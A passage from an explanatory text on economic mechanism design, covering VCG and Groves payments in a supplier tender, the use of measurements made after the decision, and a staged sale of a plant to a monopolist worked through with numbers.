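Each supplier ends up with the whole surplus, so it wants the buyer to choose correctly. If supplier 2 had won by claiming an *x* of 10, the surplus would have been 190 and supplier 2 would have received 15 less. The Groves proof holds again because the payments use the actual cost instead of one calculated from a supplier's report about the ground.

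The second report is the weakness, because supplier 1's report of its cost affects only supplier 2's payment. Supplier 1 therefore neither gains nor loses by lying. *Data-Driven Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection. Even a small bribe could persuade supplier 1 to report a cost of 85 and so give supplier 2 another 10. A supplier that wanted to hurt its rival could report 105. If suppliers expect false reports in the second stage, they may no longer have a reason to be honest in the first. Zik adds that participants often learn their payoffs long after the choice, which makes such payments impractical.

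Bergemann and colleagues extend VCG by replacing the second report with data that become available after the choice. Their mechanisms use these data to estimate the facts that affect everyone's payoffs. In the tender, an independent engineer could measure the ground during the excavation and find that it adds 75 to the cost. The buyer would then pay supplier 1 its rival's *x* of 35 plus the measured 75, for a total of 110. Supplier 1 would make a profit of 15, and no report about the ground could change the price.

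This is in effect a second-price tender for *x* alone, with the buyer covering the cost of the actual ground conditions. The example is unusually easy because the ground affects both suppliers equally. If one supplier's method suited clay and the other's suited rock, the buyer would still need their evidence about the ground to choose between them, but could use the measurement to set the payment.

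The engineer's measurement can contain random errors. In this example, the winner's cost rises one for one with the ground conditions, so those errors average out for a risk-neutral supplier. If the measurement were always 10 too high, however, supplier 1 would profit from winning whenever its *x* was less than 10 above its rival's, and would understate its *x* to win. The buyer also needs an engineer who gains nothing from the result, just as it needed someone impartial when it paid only for successful work.

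### Starting before the suppliers know everything

Zik found a solution that needs neither later data nor correlated signals. It works when participants learn their information in stages and the designer can make them commit to something between those stages.

In Zik's example, a government is deciding whether to sell a plant to a firm, which would then have a monopoly. The firm can run one test that reveals its marginal cost, the cost of each extra unit, and another that reveals its fixed cost. A low marginal cost benefits consumers as well as the firm, because it leads the firm to charge less and sell more. The fixed cost affects only the firm's profit.

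Suppose the firm can sell *Q* units at a price of 20 − *Q*, and the plant is worth 40 to society if the government keeps it. The fixed cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100.

| Marginal cost | Firm's profit before fixed cost | Benefit to consumers | Government should sell if the fixed cost is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 32 | 56 |
| 8 | 36 | 18 | 14 |

If the firm has already run both tests, no single price makes it buy the plant only when the government should sell. With a marginal cost of 4 and a fixed cost of 50, the plant is worth 14 to the firm, and the government should sell it. With a marginal cost of 8 and a fixed cost of 20, the plant is worth 16 to the firm, but the government should keep it. Any price low enough for the firm to buy in the first case is also low enough for it to buy in the second.

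The government can instead let the firm learn its marginal cost and then, before the second test, offer it a choice. The firm can take the right to buy the plant for 22, or pay 5 now for the right to buy it for 8. A firm with a marginal cost of 4 will probably want the plant, so the lower price is worth an average of 6.86 more to it, and it pays the 5. The lower price is worth an average of only 2.94 more to a firm with a marginal cost of 8, so that firm keeps the higher price. After the second test, each firm buys the plant exactly when it should.

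Zik also shows that sales with several buyers can be fully efficient for a range of value formulas, not only in exact coincidences. But the firm has to learn first the signal whose importance to society is greater relative to its importance to the firm. If the firm in the example learned its fixed cost before its marginal cost, selling in stages would do no better on average than waiting until it knew both.
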